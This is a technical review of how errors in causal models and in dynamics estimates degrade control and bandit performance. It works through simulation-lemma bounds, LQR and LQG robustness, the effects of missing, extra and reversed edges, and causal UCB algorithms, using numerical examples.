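Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh 5% of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They track the overlap instead, meaning the share of probability on which model and system still agree. After t steps it is at least 0.95 to the power t. This gives a smaller bound:

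|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

| Probability misplaced per step | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state system that always stays in the state where it starts. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. The model wrongly predicts a 5% chance per step of moving from the rewarding state to the other, which reduces the rewarding state's estimated value to 16.8, compared with a true value of 100.

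The agent's actions make no difference in that system, so it loses no reward despite the enormous value error. Engineers want to know how much reward they lose by using the policy that is best in the model instead of the one that is best in the real system. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the value error. Doubling the last column gives 18, 99.5 and 166, so even the improved bound is almost uninformative about planning once the model misplaces 1% of the probability.

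The lemma's error measure can also be large when a continuous system's prediction is only slightly wrong. Suppose a room's causal model omits a draught that cools the room by 0.2 degrees in the next hour, and random temperature variation has a standard deviation of 1 degree. The predicted and true bell curves then differ by about 8% of their probability, and Lobel and Parr's bound allows an error of 89 out of 100. If the random variation shrinks to 0.1 degrees, the difference rises to 68%. With no random variation it is 100%, although the prediction is still only 0.2 degrees off.

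*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that this kind of mismatch may be one reason learned models have a reputation for compounding errors. Practitioners often train a model to predict a state close to the real one, while the theory requires accurate probabilities. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also seeks improvement through the training objective, because a tighter analysis, it argues, cannot remove the dependence on the horizon.

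The lemma also assumes that rewards are bounded. This caps the loss in advance, so the lemma cannot describe a control system whose state grows without limit.

### Small errors in linear quadratic control

The standard test case for control with an imperfect model is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). The state x follows

x_next = A x + B u + w

where u is the action and w is random noise. The controller tries to minimise the long-run average of a weighted sum of squared states and squared actions. The matrices A and B hold the edge strengths of the causal graph, so a missing edge again counts as an error as large as its true strength.

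Certainty equivalence means estimating A and B, then designing the optimal controller as if the estimates were exact. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) prove that if neither matrix is off by more than ε, the excess cost over the optimal controller is at most C ε², where C depends on the system, so halving ε cuts the bound to a quarter.

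The square comes from the shape of the cost. An error of size ε in the matrices shifts the controller's gains by an amount proportional to ε. The optimal gains sit at the bottom of a valley, where the cost is flat, so a small shift raises the cost only by its square. For one state with x_next = 1.1 x + u + w, noise of variance 1, equal weights on state and action, and the rule u = −kx, the excess cost is exactly

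2.77 (k − 0.703)² / (1 − (1.1 − k)²)

The numerator gives the cost curve its valley. The denominator reaches zero when k falls to 0.1, because the controller then no longer overcomes the system's own growth of 10% per step. The table below shows what happens when the model underestimates the coefficient 1.1 and the engineer trusts the model.

| Model's coefficient | Error | Resulting k | Extra cost |
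|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 6.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 455% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | unlimited |

When the model error is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the added cost. As the error grows, the cost rises much faster and becomes infinite near an error of 0.9. The direction of the error also matters, since an error of 1.0 in the other direction adds 270% to the cost but leaves the system stable.

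Mania and colleagues' theorem covers only the early part of such a curve. It requires positive weights on all states and actions, a system that the actions can steer, and an ε small enough that the bound on the excess cost stays below the variance of the noise. This last condition ensures that the controller stabilises the real system, but it is strict. With the constants of the general theorem, the one-state example meets it only for errors below about 0.0007, less than a thousandth of the error that destabilises the system. The quadratic law describes the example well far outside the guaranteed range, but an engineer could not know that from the theorem.

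No single threshold for model error works for every system. Mania and colleagues give the example of a state that neither grows nor shrinks by itself, x_next = x + bu, with a tiny b. If the model sets b to zero, the action has no effect on the modelled state, and the design equations have no solution. A missing edge from action to state can therefore make certainty equivalence fail, however weak the edge is.

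### An optimal controller with almost no margin

In 1978 the control engineer John Doyle published a counterexample that shows how small a model error can be and still destabilise the system. In the problem he studied, called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, the controller receives only a noisy measurement of part of the state. The optimal controller runs a model of the system to estimate the full state, then acts on that estimate.

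Doyle's system has two states, one action and one measurement. The action's real effect is m times what the model assumes, so m = 1 for a perfect model. Let q be the weight on state deviations and σ the strength of the random disturbances, and define g = 2 + √(4 + q) and h = 2 + √(4 + σ). The loop becomes unstable once m exceeds 1 + 1/(gh). With q = σ = 1, the action can be at most 5.6% stronger than the model assumes. The limit falls to 1% with q = σ = 60 and to 0.01% with q = σ = 9,600. Each controller is optimal for its model, but the margin approaches zero as q and σ grow.

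*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) analyses a version where the controller acts ten times a second. That loop is stable only while m lies between 0.9802 and 1.0007, so an action 0.1% stronger than expected is enough to make the system diverge. The model's causal graph still has every edge present and pointing the right way, so its structural Hamming distance (SHD) from the true graph is 0.

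Controllers that measure the whole state do not have this weakness, and according to the same paper, their margins are provably good. The weakness comes from using the model to estimate hidden states, because the controller then acts on the model's errors as if they were facts about the system. Doyle's system is unstable without control, but stable systems can have poor margins too.

Mania and colleagues also prove a quadratic law for LQG. The law holds for each system once the model error is small enough, but no single threshold works for all systems, so the result does not contradict Doyle. They note that their bound uses properties of the individual system to measure how much error that system can tolerate.

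### Missing edges that close a loop

A small invented system shows how the structure of an error can matter more than its size. Two quantities each grow by 10% per step if left alone, and each can also affect the other:

x1_next = 1.1 x1 + c x2 + u1

x2_next = 1.1 x2 + d x1 + u2

The controller's model sets c and d to zero, and the controller sets each action to −0.6 times the corresponding state. If the model is right, each deviation halves at every step. Otherwise, the deviations change at each step according to a matrix with 0.5 in both diagonal entries and c and d in the other two. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which the basic patterns of deviation grow or shrink per step, are 0.5 ± √(cd). The closed-loop system is stable if both eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1.

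The last column of the table is the sum of all future squared deviations when both states start at 1 and there is no noise. A controller that knew the couplings could cancel them and reduce this sum to 2.7 in every row.

| c | d | SHD | Largest coefficient error | Largest eigenvalue (size) | Total squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
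| 0.6 | −0.6 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 5.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | unlimited |

With c = 0.6 and d = 0, the second state briefly pushes the first up to 1.1, and then both die out. With both couplings at 0.4, the system still settles, but it takes 22 steps instead of four to shrink a deviation to a tenth of its size. With both at 0.6, the states push each other up faster than the controller can damp them, and the deviations grow by 10% per step.

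Neither the SHD nor the error size as Mania and colleagues measure it predicts whether the system stays stable. The last three rows all have an SHD of 2. The error size is 0.6 in three rows, two of which are stable. Stability depends on the product cd, the strength of the loop from one state through the other and back. The system diverges when cd exceeds 0.25. If the two couplings have opposite signs, the loop counteracts the deviation, and the states oscillate as they settle.

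A missing edge that closes no loop cannot destabilise this system, however strong the edge is. *Distributed Design for Decentralized Control using Chordal Decomposition and ADMM* (2017) proves this in general for separately controlled subsystems. If their couplings contain no directed cycle, the whole system is stable exactly when each subsystem is stable by itself. A stable system can still move far from rest before it settles. With c = 100 and d = 0, the first state jumps from 1 to 100.5 before it returns to rest, which might break a real machine.

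The same failure occurs in a realistic model of two power units joined by a transmission line. *Plug-and-play voltage and frequency control of islanded microgrids with meshed topology* (2014) designs an LQR controller for each unit as though the line did not couple them. Each unit is stable in isolation with its own controller, but the coupled system is unstable. Deviations do not grow in the coupled system without the controllers, so the instability comes from designing them for the wrong structure. The demonstration uses only one set of electrical parameters and does not vary the coupling strength. *Optimal Structured Static State-Feedback Control Design with Limited Model Information* (2011) describes earlier work showing that separately designed controllers perform well when the coupling is negligible but lose their stability guarantee as it grows.

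### Invented edges can do the same

The structural intervention distance does not penalise extra edges in a causal graph, because a learner with enough data can find that they have no effect. But a controller that has already assigned those edges a nonzero effect will act as if that effect were real.

If the same two states have no couplings but the controller's model sets both couplings to 0.6, the controller applies u1 = −0.6 x1 − 0.6 x2 and u2 = −0.6 x2 − 0.6 x1. The second term in each is meant to cancel a coupling. Since there is nothing to cancel, these terms couple the states, at −0.6 each way. The resulting system has eigenvalues 1.1 and −0.1, so two invented edges destabilise it just as two missing ones did.

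This failure is easy to miss in a test. If both states start at 1, they shrink to −0.1 in one step, faster than under the correct controller, because the eigenvalue for this pattern is −0.1. If one starts at 1 and the other at −1, they grow by 10% per step. Any noise contains some of this second pattern, so the system eventually diverges from every starting point. If the controller's model had contained only one of the two false edges, there would have been no loop and the system would have remained stable.

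In these examples, whether an error causes gradual loss or collapse depends on which feedback loop it closes and on that loop's sign and strength. The controller is part of the loop, so the same wrong edge can be harmless under one policy and cause collapse under another. Experiments that compare the harm from missing, extra and reversed edges therefore need to report the policy as well as the graph.

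### What robust control protects against, and what it costs

Robust control starts from a set of possible models and looks for a controller that stabilises all of them. Its basic tool is the small-gain condition: if a signal comes back weaker each time it travels round a loop, it dies out. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, apply this to model error. Write Δ_A and Δ_B for the errors in the two matrices and K for the controller's gains. The condition concerns the product

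(Δ_A + Δ_B K) × (response of the modelled loop to a disturbance)

If this product amplifies no frequency by a factor of 1 or more, the controller stabilises the real system.

In the two-state example, the modelled loop halves a deviation at each step, so a constant push of 1 builds up to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The missing couplings feed that deviation back with a strength of at most the larger of |c| and |d|. The condition therefore holds if |c| and |d| are both below 0.5. It holds for two couplings of 0.4, where the system is stable, and fails for two couplings of 0.6, where it is unstable. But it also fails for c = 0.6 with d = 0, and for c = 0.6 with d = −0.6, although both systems are stable. The condition uses only the size of the error and ignores its direction and sign, so it guarantees stability when it holds but can fail for stable systems.

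Dean and colleagues base a design procedure on this condition. It estimates the matrices from experiments, estimates how wrong they could be, and picks the controller with the lowest guaranteed cost among those that satisfy the condition. They prove that the excess cost grows at most in proportion to the error. This is worse than the quadratic law for small errors, but the guarantee covers much larger errors. In the one-state example, it holds up to an error of about 0.12 in the coefficient 1.1, compared with 0.0007 for certainty equivalence.

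They also compared the two approaches in a simulation of three weakly coupled states that drift slowly away from rest. After 60 experimental runs, certainty equivalence stabilised the true system in roughly 80 of 100 repetitions. When it worked, it often performed better than the robust controllers, but it gave no warning when it failed. The robust procedure reports when the uncertainty is too large for it to find a solution, which at least alerts the engineer to collect more data. Much of the robust controllers' performance loss came from optimising a pessimistic bound. A variant that required stability but otherwise treated the model as correct performed nearly ten times better than the full procedure.

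*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) narrows the gap by proving that the excess cost of a robust controller can fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of experiments, instead of 1/√N as in the earlier analysis. The excess cost of certainty equivalence falls at the same rate with a smaller constant, but the robust method's guarantee can hold after far fewer experiments. Apart from terms common to both methods, the number of experiments that suffices for certainty equivalence grows with the tenth power of a measure of how costly the system is to control. For the robust method, it grows with the larger of the fourth power of that measure and a term for how hard the system is to stabilise under uncertainty. Because these numbers are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, they suggest but don't prove that the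 robust method needs fewer experiments.

Fujinami and colleagues also study domain randomization, which chooses the controller with the lowest average cost over many plausible models. A controller that fails to stabilise a non-negligible share of those models has an infinite average cost, so the method rules it out without optimising for the worst model. Domain randomization matches certainty equivalence when data are plentiful and, unlike the robust method, scales to large problems. The researchers conjecture that it needs an amount of data between the other two methods' requirements before it works. Their simulations support this, but they have not proved it.

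All these methods protect only against models in the set they are designed for. Using a causal graph as a fixed constraint shrinks that set by excluding every model with an edge the graph omits. A robust design that allows for errors in the two coefficients of 1.1 but assumes no coupling can still admit the controller that diverges.

A controller can allow for possible couplings with little loss of performance. With equal weights on state and action and no coupling, a gain of 0.6 gives a loss 2.2% above the minimum, and a gain of 0.8 gives a loss 1.6% above it. An engineer who trusts the graph therefore has little reason to prefer either gain. But if both couplings are actually 0.6, the system diverges with a gain of 0.6 and stays stable with a gain of 0.8, which gives a largest eigenvalue of 0.9.

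## Which wrong edges do the most harm?

In the two-state example, extra edges destabilised the system as easily as missing ones, because the controller gave them a fixed strength and acted on it. Many methods instead take only the edges and their directions from the graph and estimate the strengths from data. For these methods, extra edges usually do the least harm and reversed edges often do the most.

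### What more data can repair

Take the heated room over a single hour. Let R be the room temperature and T the thermometer reading, both relative to their averages without heating. Each kilowatt of heater power H adds 2 degrees:

R = 2H + U_R

T = R + U_T

Both noise terms have variance 1. In the records, the heater ran at 1 kilowatt in a random half of the hours and was off in the rest. A learner fits an equation for R by least squares, using R's parents in its graph as inputs. The table shows the result with unlimited records, and the power a controller would then choose to warm the room by 2 degrees.

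| Graph | Fitted equation for R | Average squared error | Power chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2H | 1 | 1 kW |
| Extra edge from a lamp to R | 2H + 0 × lamp | 1 | 1 kW |
| Missing edge H → R | 1 | 2 | none |
| Reversed edge, T → R | H + 0.5T | 0.5 | 2 kW |

The lamp's weight tends to zero because the lamp has no effect on the room. With few records the estimate is noisy, and each unneeded input raises the expected squared error by about 1/n of the noise variance, where n is the number of records. The increase is about 10% with 10 records and 0.1% with 1,000. A model with an extra edge therefore needs more data to reach the same accuracy, but the harm shrinks as records accumulate.

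If the edge from the heater is missing, the best equation for R is a constant, and its squared error stays at 2 however many records the learner collects. The omission can also distort the weight of an edge that the graph correctly includes. If the room has two such heaters that the previous occupant always ran together, and the graph omits one, the fit gives the other a weight of 4 instead of 2.

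A reversed edge combines a missing arrow with a false one. The false arrow's fitted effect does not shrink to zero, because the thermometer reading predicts the room temperature. The model therefore attributes half of the heater's effect to the thermometer. The controller then uses twice the power it needs and overheats the room by 2 degrees, even though the graph's arrow from heater to room is correct. A more accurate thermometer makes the error larger. If its noise variance falls from 1 to 0.1, the heater's fitted effect drops to 0.18 degrees per kilowatt, and the controller sets the heater to 11 kilowatts.

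The reversed graph also has the lowest squared error in the table, so a learner that selects graphs by how well they predict passive records would choose it. The structural intervention distance would not detect the error either, because it takes the heater's effect directly from the records. The estimated effect is wrong only when a model predicts each variable from its supposed parents.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, whose ranking of errors remains untested, goes too far in claiming that no choice of experiments can resolve a reversed edge. If the learner sets the thermometer reading at random, for example with a match, the reading no longer follows the room. An equation for R fitted only to those records gives the thermometer a weight of zero and the heater its true weight of 2. The arrow from room to thermometer is still missing, but a policy that only has to warm the room works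 without it.

### Extra edges in a causal bandit

Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models*, tested extra edges in a sequence of decisions. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and nothing carries over from one round to the next. Its regret is the total reward it loses over all rounds compared with always taking the best action. Here an action is a set of variables to intervene on, so N variables give 2^N possible actions. Each intervention changes how strongly a variable responds to its parents.

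Their algorithm, LinSEM-UCB, needs the graph but not the strengths. It estimates two sets of strengths for each variable, one with and one without an intervention, and uses them to calculate the expected reward of every action. The simulations use a faster variant based on Thompson sampling. In each round, it draws a plausible set of strengths from its current estimates and takes the action that would be best if they were correct.

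The test graphs have L layers of d variables. Every variable affects all variables in the next layer, and the last layer affects the reward. With d = 3 and L = 2, that makes 7 variables including the reward, 12 edges and 128 possible actions. The researchers gave the learner a graph with two false edges, placed at random without creating cycles, and measured the regret after 5,000 rounds for several values of d and L. They describe the regret as "only slightly worse" than with the correct graph, and chart the difference without stating a percentage.

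A small loss is what the lamp example would suggest. In the graph with 12 edges, the learner already has to estimate 24 edge strengths, and two false edges add four more. The theoretical limit on regret is much more pessimistic. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

d^(L + 1/2) × √(NT)

for T rounds. In this formula, d is the largest number of parents of any variable and L the length of the longest path. A false edge between two variables in the second layer gives one of them a fourth parent and lengthens the longest path from two steps to three. The first factor then rises from about 16 to 128. The theorem does not cover the variant in the simulations, but the contrast suggests that the limit greatly overstates what an extra edge costs.

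The experiment kept every true parent in the graph, so the correct strengths were always among those the learner could find. The graph also had no cycles, so no false edge could run from an effect back to its cause, as one did in the thermometer example. Varıcı and colleagues had in mind an expert who includes every edge that might exist, and they did not test missing or reversed edges. If a missing edge makes the learner settle on the wrong action, the learner loses reward in every round and its regret never stops growing. Varıcı and colleagues also state that regret remained sublinear with the false edges, meaning that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but a comparison at 5,000 rounds alone cannot establish that.

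One of their proofs shows why the position of an edge matters. It uses two systems that differ in the strength of a single edge. A learner can hardly use data to tell the systems apart, yet they have different best actions because the edge influences the reward along many paths. With d = 3 and L = 4, an edge between the first two layers leads into nine paths to the reward, while an edge from the last layer leads into one. If the effects along the nine paths add up, a small error in an early edge can reduce the reward more than a larger error in an edge near the reward.

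### Missing edges that change nothing

Some missing edges do no harm. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) studies a mobile health app that decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. The reward, a measure of the user's commitment to being active, arrives once a day. The method uses an expert's causal graph to choose which past observations go into the policy's state. The state must contain enough information that, given the state and the current action, the rest of the history adds no information about future rewards.

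In the example graph, a suggestion affects the reward only through two immediate responses, one of which is the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The state contains the day's earlier responses, the current context and two values from the end of the previous day. It leaves out earlier suggestions and earlier contexts because they affect the reward only through the earlier responses.

Suppose the context affects the second response, but the expert has left that arrow out of the graph. Earlier contexts then influence the reward by another route, but it passes through a response that is already in the state, so the definition gives the same state with or without the arrow. If a learner uses the graph only to build the state and estimates the value of actions from rewards, its policy stays the same too.

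Other omissions would matter. If the expert left out the edges from the step counts to the reward, the smallest state that fits the graph would exclude the step counts, and the policy could not respond to an inactive morning. If frequent suggestions also irritated users and lowered the reward directly, the state would have to include earlier suggestions. Gao and colleagues report that their algorithm was robust to wrong graph assumptions in tests, but their definition of the state implies that this robustness depends on which assumptions are wrong, so the result does not apply to missing edges in general.

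### Two comparisons from outside control

Two studies from 2026 compared all three types of error, though neither involved a control policy. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies how to assign credit for a neural network's prediction to its inputs. In one test, the network uses the activity of a simulated cell's genes to predict how far the cell has developed. The method uses a causal graph of the genes to trace the prediction back to the regulators that drive development. With the correct graph, it scored 97.8 on a scale where a random ranking of genes scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

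In *NoisyCausal*, Xu and Fu (2026) gave a language model short stories with causal questions and a written description of the causal graph, which had three to seven variables. With correct graphs, the model answered 85.0% of 1,000 questions correctly. The table shows how many points accuracy fell with each error in the graph.

| Type of error | Michiels and colleagues, 25% of edges | Michiels and colleagues, 75% of edges | Xu and Fu, one edge |
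|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 4.5 | 27.4 | 3.3 |
| Extra | 1.4 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Reversed | 19.2 | 47.1 | 11.8 |

The gene results in the table are for errors among the genes that drive development. Removing half of the edges lowered the score by 8.3 points, and reversing a quarter of them lowered it more. The losses from extra edges are hard to distinguish from chance, because the score with the correct graph had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across five runs. Which genes the errors affected mattered even more than the type of error. When Michiels and colleagues made the same errors among housekeeping genes, which play no part in development, the score never fell by more than 1.4 points, even with most of the edges reversed.

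Reversed edges did the most harm in both studies. Extra edges were nearly harmless in Michiels and colleagues' study but worse than missing edges in the language model study, probably because only the first estimated edge strengths from data. Michiels and colleagues refitted the strengths for each graph with extra or reversed edges, and they hypothesize that a false edge's weight shrinks towards zero because the data contain no signal for it. The language model is given the false edge as a fact in its prompt, with no fitted strength that could shrink.

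Missing edges may also have done unusually little harm to the language model's performance, because the story in the prompt still described the relationship that the graph left out. A policy whose inputs depend on the graph has no other source of information about that relationship. The two studies differ in other ways too. For example, one wrong edge is a large share of a graph with three to seven variables. The comparison therefore does not prove that refitting explains the whole difference.

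A wrong graph could also be worse than none. In a separate test by Xu and Fu, the language model answered 80.7% of questions correctly with their full method, 65.3% without a graph and 60.9% with a randomly rewired graph.

### When the ranking holds

According to the evidence, the harm from each type of wrong edge depends on the method and its data. If the method re-estimates edge strengths from enough data, extra edges do the least harm, missing edges hurt the policy by as much as the lost information would have helped it, and reversed edges tend to do the most harm. If the strengths are fixed or the method treats each arrow as a fact, an extra edge can do more harm than a missing one.

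Even when edge strengths are re-estimated, an extra edge's weight shrinks toward zero only if nothing outside the graph links its two variables. Suppose people use the lamp more on dark, cold days and the records omit the weather. The fitted model then gives the lamp a negative effect on room temperature, and a controller using that model will switch the lamp off to warm the room. Varıcı and colleagues placed false edges at random in systems without hidden confounders, so this error could not occur in their tests. Causal discovery is more likely to add a false edge where a hidden confounder makes two variables move together, and more data of the same kind will not remove that edge. Tests with random extra edges may therefore make learned graphs look safer than they are.

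None of these studies compares the three types of error by their effect on a control policy's return. A study that did would have to remove, add and reverse equal numbers of edges in the same graph, train the policy once with re-estimated edge strengths and once with fixed ones, and vary the amount of data. If the rule is right, then as data accumulate, the loss from extra edges should shrink only if the strengths are re-estimated, and the loss from missing edges should level off above zero.

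The tests would also need to vary the strength of the affected edges and whether the errors lie on or off the paths from the actions to the reward. Some of the test systems should contain feedback, because even a briefly overestimated extra edge could then close a loop and destabilise the system before the data had corrected its weight. This could not happen in the bandit experiment, where nothing carried over between rounds.

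## When does a wrong causal assumption cost reward without limit?

In Varıcı and colleagues' bandit experiment, two extra edges in the learner's graph reduced its reward only slightly, because the graph still contained every true edge. A missing edge can do much more harm. In some bandit problems, a learner whose graph lacks one true edge loses a fixed amount of reward in every round, however much data it collects, so its regret grows without limit.

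### Two ways to score an action

Upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm, gives each action a score and takes the action with the highest one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and T rounds to play, the score of action a is

score(a) = average reward from a + √(log T / n_a)

where n_a is the number of times UCB has tried a. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for an action with few trials, so UCB keeps returning to that action until the data show that it is worse. For A actions, Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022), in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*, give the bound

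regret ≤ 2A + 4√(2AT log T)

which is of order √(AT), apart from the logarithm.

UCB learns about each action separately, which is slow when there are many. Causal UCB (C-UCB), from Lu, Meisami and colleagues (2019), in *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge*, shares data between actions. It needs a variable Z, observed after each action, that carries the action's whole effect on the reward, so that the graph is action → Z → reward. If that graph is right, a given value z leads to the same average reward whichever action produced it. C-UCB therefore pools all rounds with the same z:

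score(a) = Σ P(z | a) × (average reward with z + √(log T / n_z))

The sum runs over the values of Z, and n_z counts the rounds in which z occurred. The algorithm receives the probabilities P(z | a) in advance. Write |Z| for the number of values Z can take. If the graph and the probabilities are right, Bilodeau and colleagues' bound is

regret ≤ 2|Z| + 6√(|Z|T log T) + (log T)√(2T)

The regret bound for C-UCB is of order √(|Z|T), which does not depend on the number of actions. With 1,000 actions, two values of Z and a million rounds, the bound is about 51,000 for C-UCB and 667,000 for UCB.

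### A missing edge that data cannot correct

Suppose a company installs heaters in one flat after another, choosing between two models each time. Z records whether the flat reaches 20 degrees, and the reward is 1 if the tenant is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Each model reaches 20 degrees in half of the flats where it is installed, but one model is noisy. The company's causal graph is heater → temperature → satisfaction, which omits the direct effect of the noise on satisfaction.

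| Heater | Satisfied if the flat reaches 20 degrees | Satisfied if it does not | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Noisy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

C-UCB computes one average for warm flats and one for cold flats, then scores both heaters by giving each average a weight of one half. The heaters therefore have identical scores in every round, whatever the data. If the algorithm breaks ties by choosing the first heater on its list, and that is the noisy one, it installs noisy heaters forever. Over a million flats, the company ends up with 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 200,000 fewer satisfied tenants than with the other heater.

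UCB's bound for the same problem is about 30,000, but its actual loss would be far smaller. UCB stops choosing the noisy heater once that heater's bonus falls below the difference of 0.2, which takes roughly 350 trials and leaves about 70 fewer tenants satisfied. Pooling also offered C-UCB no advantage with only two actions, since its bound is higher than UCB's even with a correct graph.

An exact tie is a special case, and a more favourable ordering of the list would have caused no regret. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the failure does not depend on ties. For any number of actions greater than one, they construct a problem in which C-UCB's long-run regret is at least T/120, even if it is given the exact probabilities for Z and whatever the setting of the bonus. Their example uses the following numbers.

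| Action | Chance that Z = 1 | Reward if Z = 1 | Reward if Z = 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 6/8 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.667 |
| Worse | 7/8 | 4/6 | 2/6 | 0.625 |

With either action, Z = 1 goes with a higher reward than Z = 0. C-UCB therefore estimates a higher reward for Z = 1 and favors the action that produces it more often, which is the worse one. No mixture of data from the two actions can reverse this. In the long run, C-UCB takes the worse action almost every time and loses 1/24 per round, five times the rate in the theorem.

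Comparing the algorithm's predicted rewards with the rewards it receives would not reveal its error. Once nearly all its data come from the worse action, it correctly predicts that action's average reward of 0.625. It underestimates the average reward of the better action, at 0.583 instead of 0.667, but it no longer takes that action.

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that any algorithm that rules out actions by assumption instead of by data can fail this way. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits*, construct a similar case for phased elimination, another causal algorithm, which tests a selection of actions and discards those that look inferior. In one instance, three actions each lead to a different value of Z and give rewards of 0, 0 and 0.5. A fourth action leads to the first or second value with equal probability and always gives a reward of 1. A version of the algorithm tests the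 first three actions, observes no reward at the first two values of Z, and discards the fourth action without ever trying it. It then loses 0.5 in every round compared with choosing the fourth action.

A hidden confounder can cause the same error even when every edge between the observed variables is right. Suppose good insulation warms a flat and keeps out street noise, but the company does not record insulation. A strong heater warms even badly insulated flats, while a weak one warms only well-insulated ones. The flats that the weak heater warms are therefore quieter on average, so satisfaction in warm flats depends on the heater, and C-UCB should not pool data from warm flats across heaters. A hidden variable that affects only the choice of action and the reward is harmless if the algorithm always sets the action itself, because the variable then cannot influence the action.

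Ignoring causal information can also produce linear regret. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a problem from Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl in which the action a person is inclined to take carries information about a hidden confounder. A standard bandit algorithm that ignores this inclination has linear regret relative to a policy that uses it to choose actions.

### Small errors in the probabilities

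C-UCB can also have the right graph but slightly wrong values for P(z | a). For each action, add up the differences between the supplied and true probabilities over all values of Z, and let ε be the largest of these sums. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the error adds at most

2ε(1 + √(log T))T

to the regret bound. If the company believes that a heater warms 50.5% of flats when the true figure is 50%, then ε = 0.01 and the extra term over a million rounds is about 94,000. This is more than the whole bound for exact probabilities. To keep the extra term from dominating, ε must shrink roughly in proportion to √(|Z|/T), which here means an error of about 0.07 percentage points.

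The bound is pessimistic. Once the pooled averages are accurate, probabilities with ε = 0.01 can make C-UCB choose an action at most 0.01 worse than the best one, which loses up to 10,000 in reward over a million rounds. The loss still grows in proportion to T because C-UCB never revises the probabilities.

A weak missing edge behaves in a similar way. Suppose that, for any given z, switching actions changes the expected reward by at most η. Each pooled average is a mixture of the averages for individual actions, so it differs from each of them by at most η. Once the bonuses have shrunk, the action C-UCB chooses is therefore at most 2η worse than the best one. This limit on the loss per round is proportional to η, so the policy degrades gradually as the edge gets stronger, but the total loss still has no limit as the rounds continue.

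The same kind of term appears when a learner wrongly assumes that rewards are a linear function of an action's features. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites earlier regret bounds with a term of ε√d × T, where ε is the error of the linear model and d is the number of features. Liu and colleagues show that the causal problem with wrong probabilities is a special case of this linear problem.

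A learner with no information about P(z | a) provably cannot improve on regret of order √(AT) in the worst case, even if its graph is right. The graph lets the learner pool data across actions, but the learner needs these probabilities to score each action from the pooled averages.

### Testing the graph while using it

Bilodeau and colleagues designed an algorithm, HAC-UCB, that starts with C-UCB and switches to UCB if the data contradict the causal assumption. It works as follows:

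1. Try every action equally often, for about 4√T rounds in total, and estimate P(z | a). If the supplied probabilities are too far from this estimate, replace them.
2. Try every action equally often for about another √T rounds.
3. Before each later round, compute both the UCB score and the C-UCB score of every action. If the two agree within a tolerance for every action, take the action that C-UCB recommends.
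4. If they disagree by more than the tolerance for any action, switch to UCB and never return to C-UCB.

The forced trials provide the evidence that C-UCB alone would never collect. In the heater example, they give HAC-UCB 2,500 trials of the quiet heater, enough to estimate its satisfaction rate directly. If the graph is right, the test rarely triggers a switch, and the regret stays at C-UCB's order of √(|Z|T). If the graph is wrong, the regret is at most of order T^(3/4) × √(A|Z|), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is still sublinear in T.

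That guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. With a million flats planned, UCB's score for the quiet heater is about 0.67 after the forced trials, and C-UCB's falls to about 0.40 as data from noisy heaters accumulate. The difference of 0.27 is within the tolerance of 0.38, so HAC-UCB keeps following C-UCB and loses almost the full 200,000. With ten million flats planned, the tolerance is about 0.23 and the difference about 0.24, so HAC-UCB would usually switch, but only after several hundred thousand flats. The theoretical bound for this example exceeds the total possible reward until about 100 billion rounds.

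Bilodeau and colleagues also compared the algorithms in simulations, averaging 300 runs per setting and supplying exact probabilities for Z. In the test with a correct graph, the best action led to the better value of Z in 99.95% of rounds, and every other action did so in 0.05%. C-UCB and HAC-UCB had almost identical regret. Their regret did not rise when the researchers added actions, but UCB's did. In the test with a wrong graph, C-UCB and a related causal algorithm, C-UCB-2, had linear regret. HAC-UCB avoided linear regret by switching, but still had more regret than UCB. The researchers plotted these regrets but did not state their values.

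The experiments also included Corral, a general method for combining bandit algorithms, with UCB and C-UCB as its components. Corral avoided linear regret under the wrong graph but seemed to do worse than HAC-UCB in long runs. Even under the correct graph, it did worse than plain UCB, which doesn't use the graph.

### Why no algorithm gets both benefits

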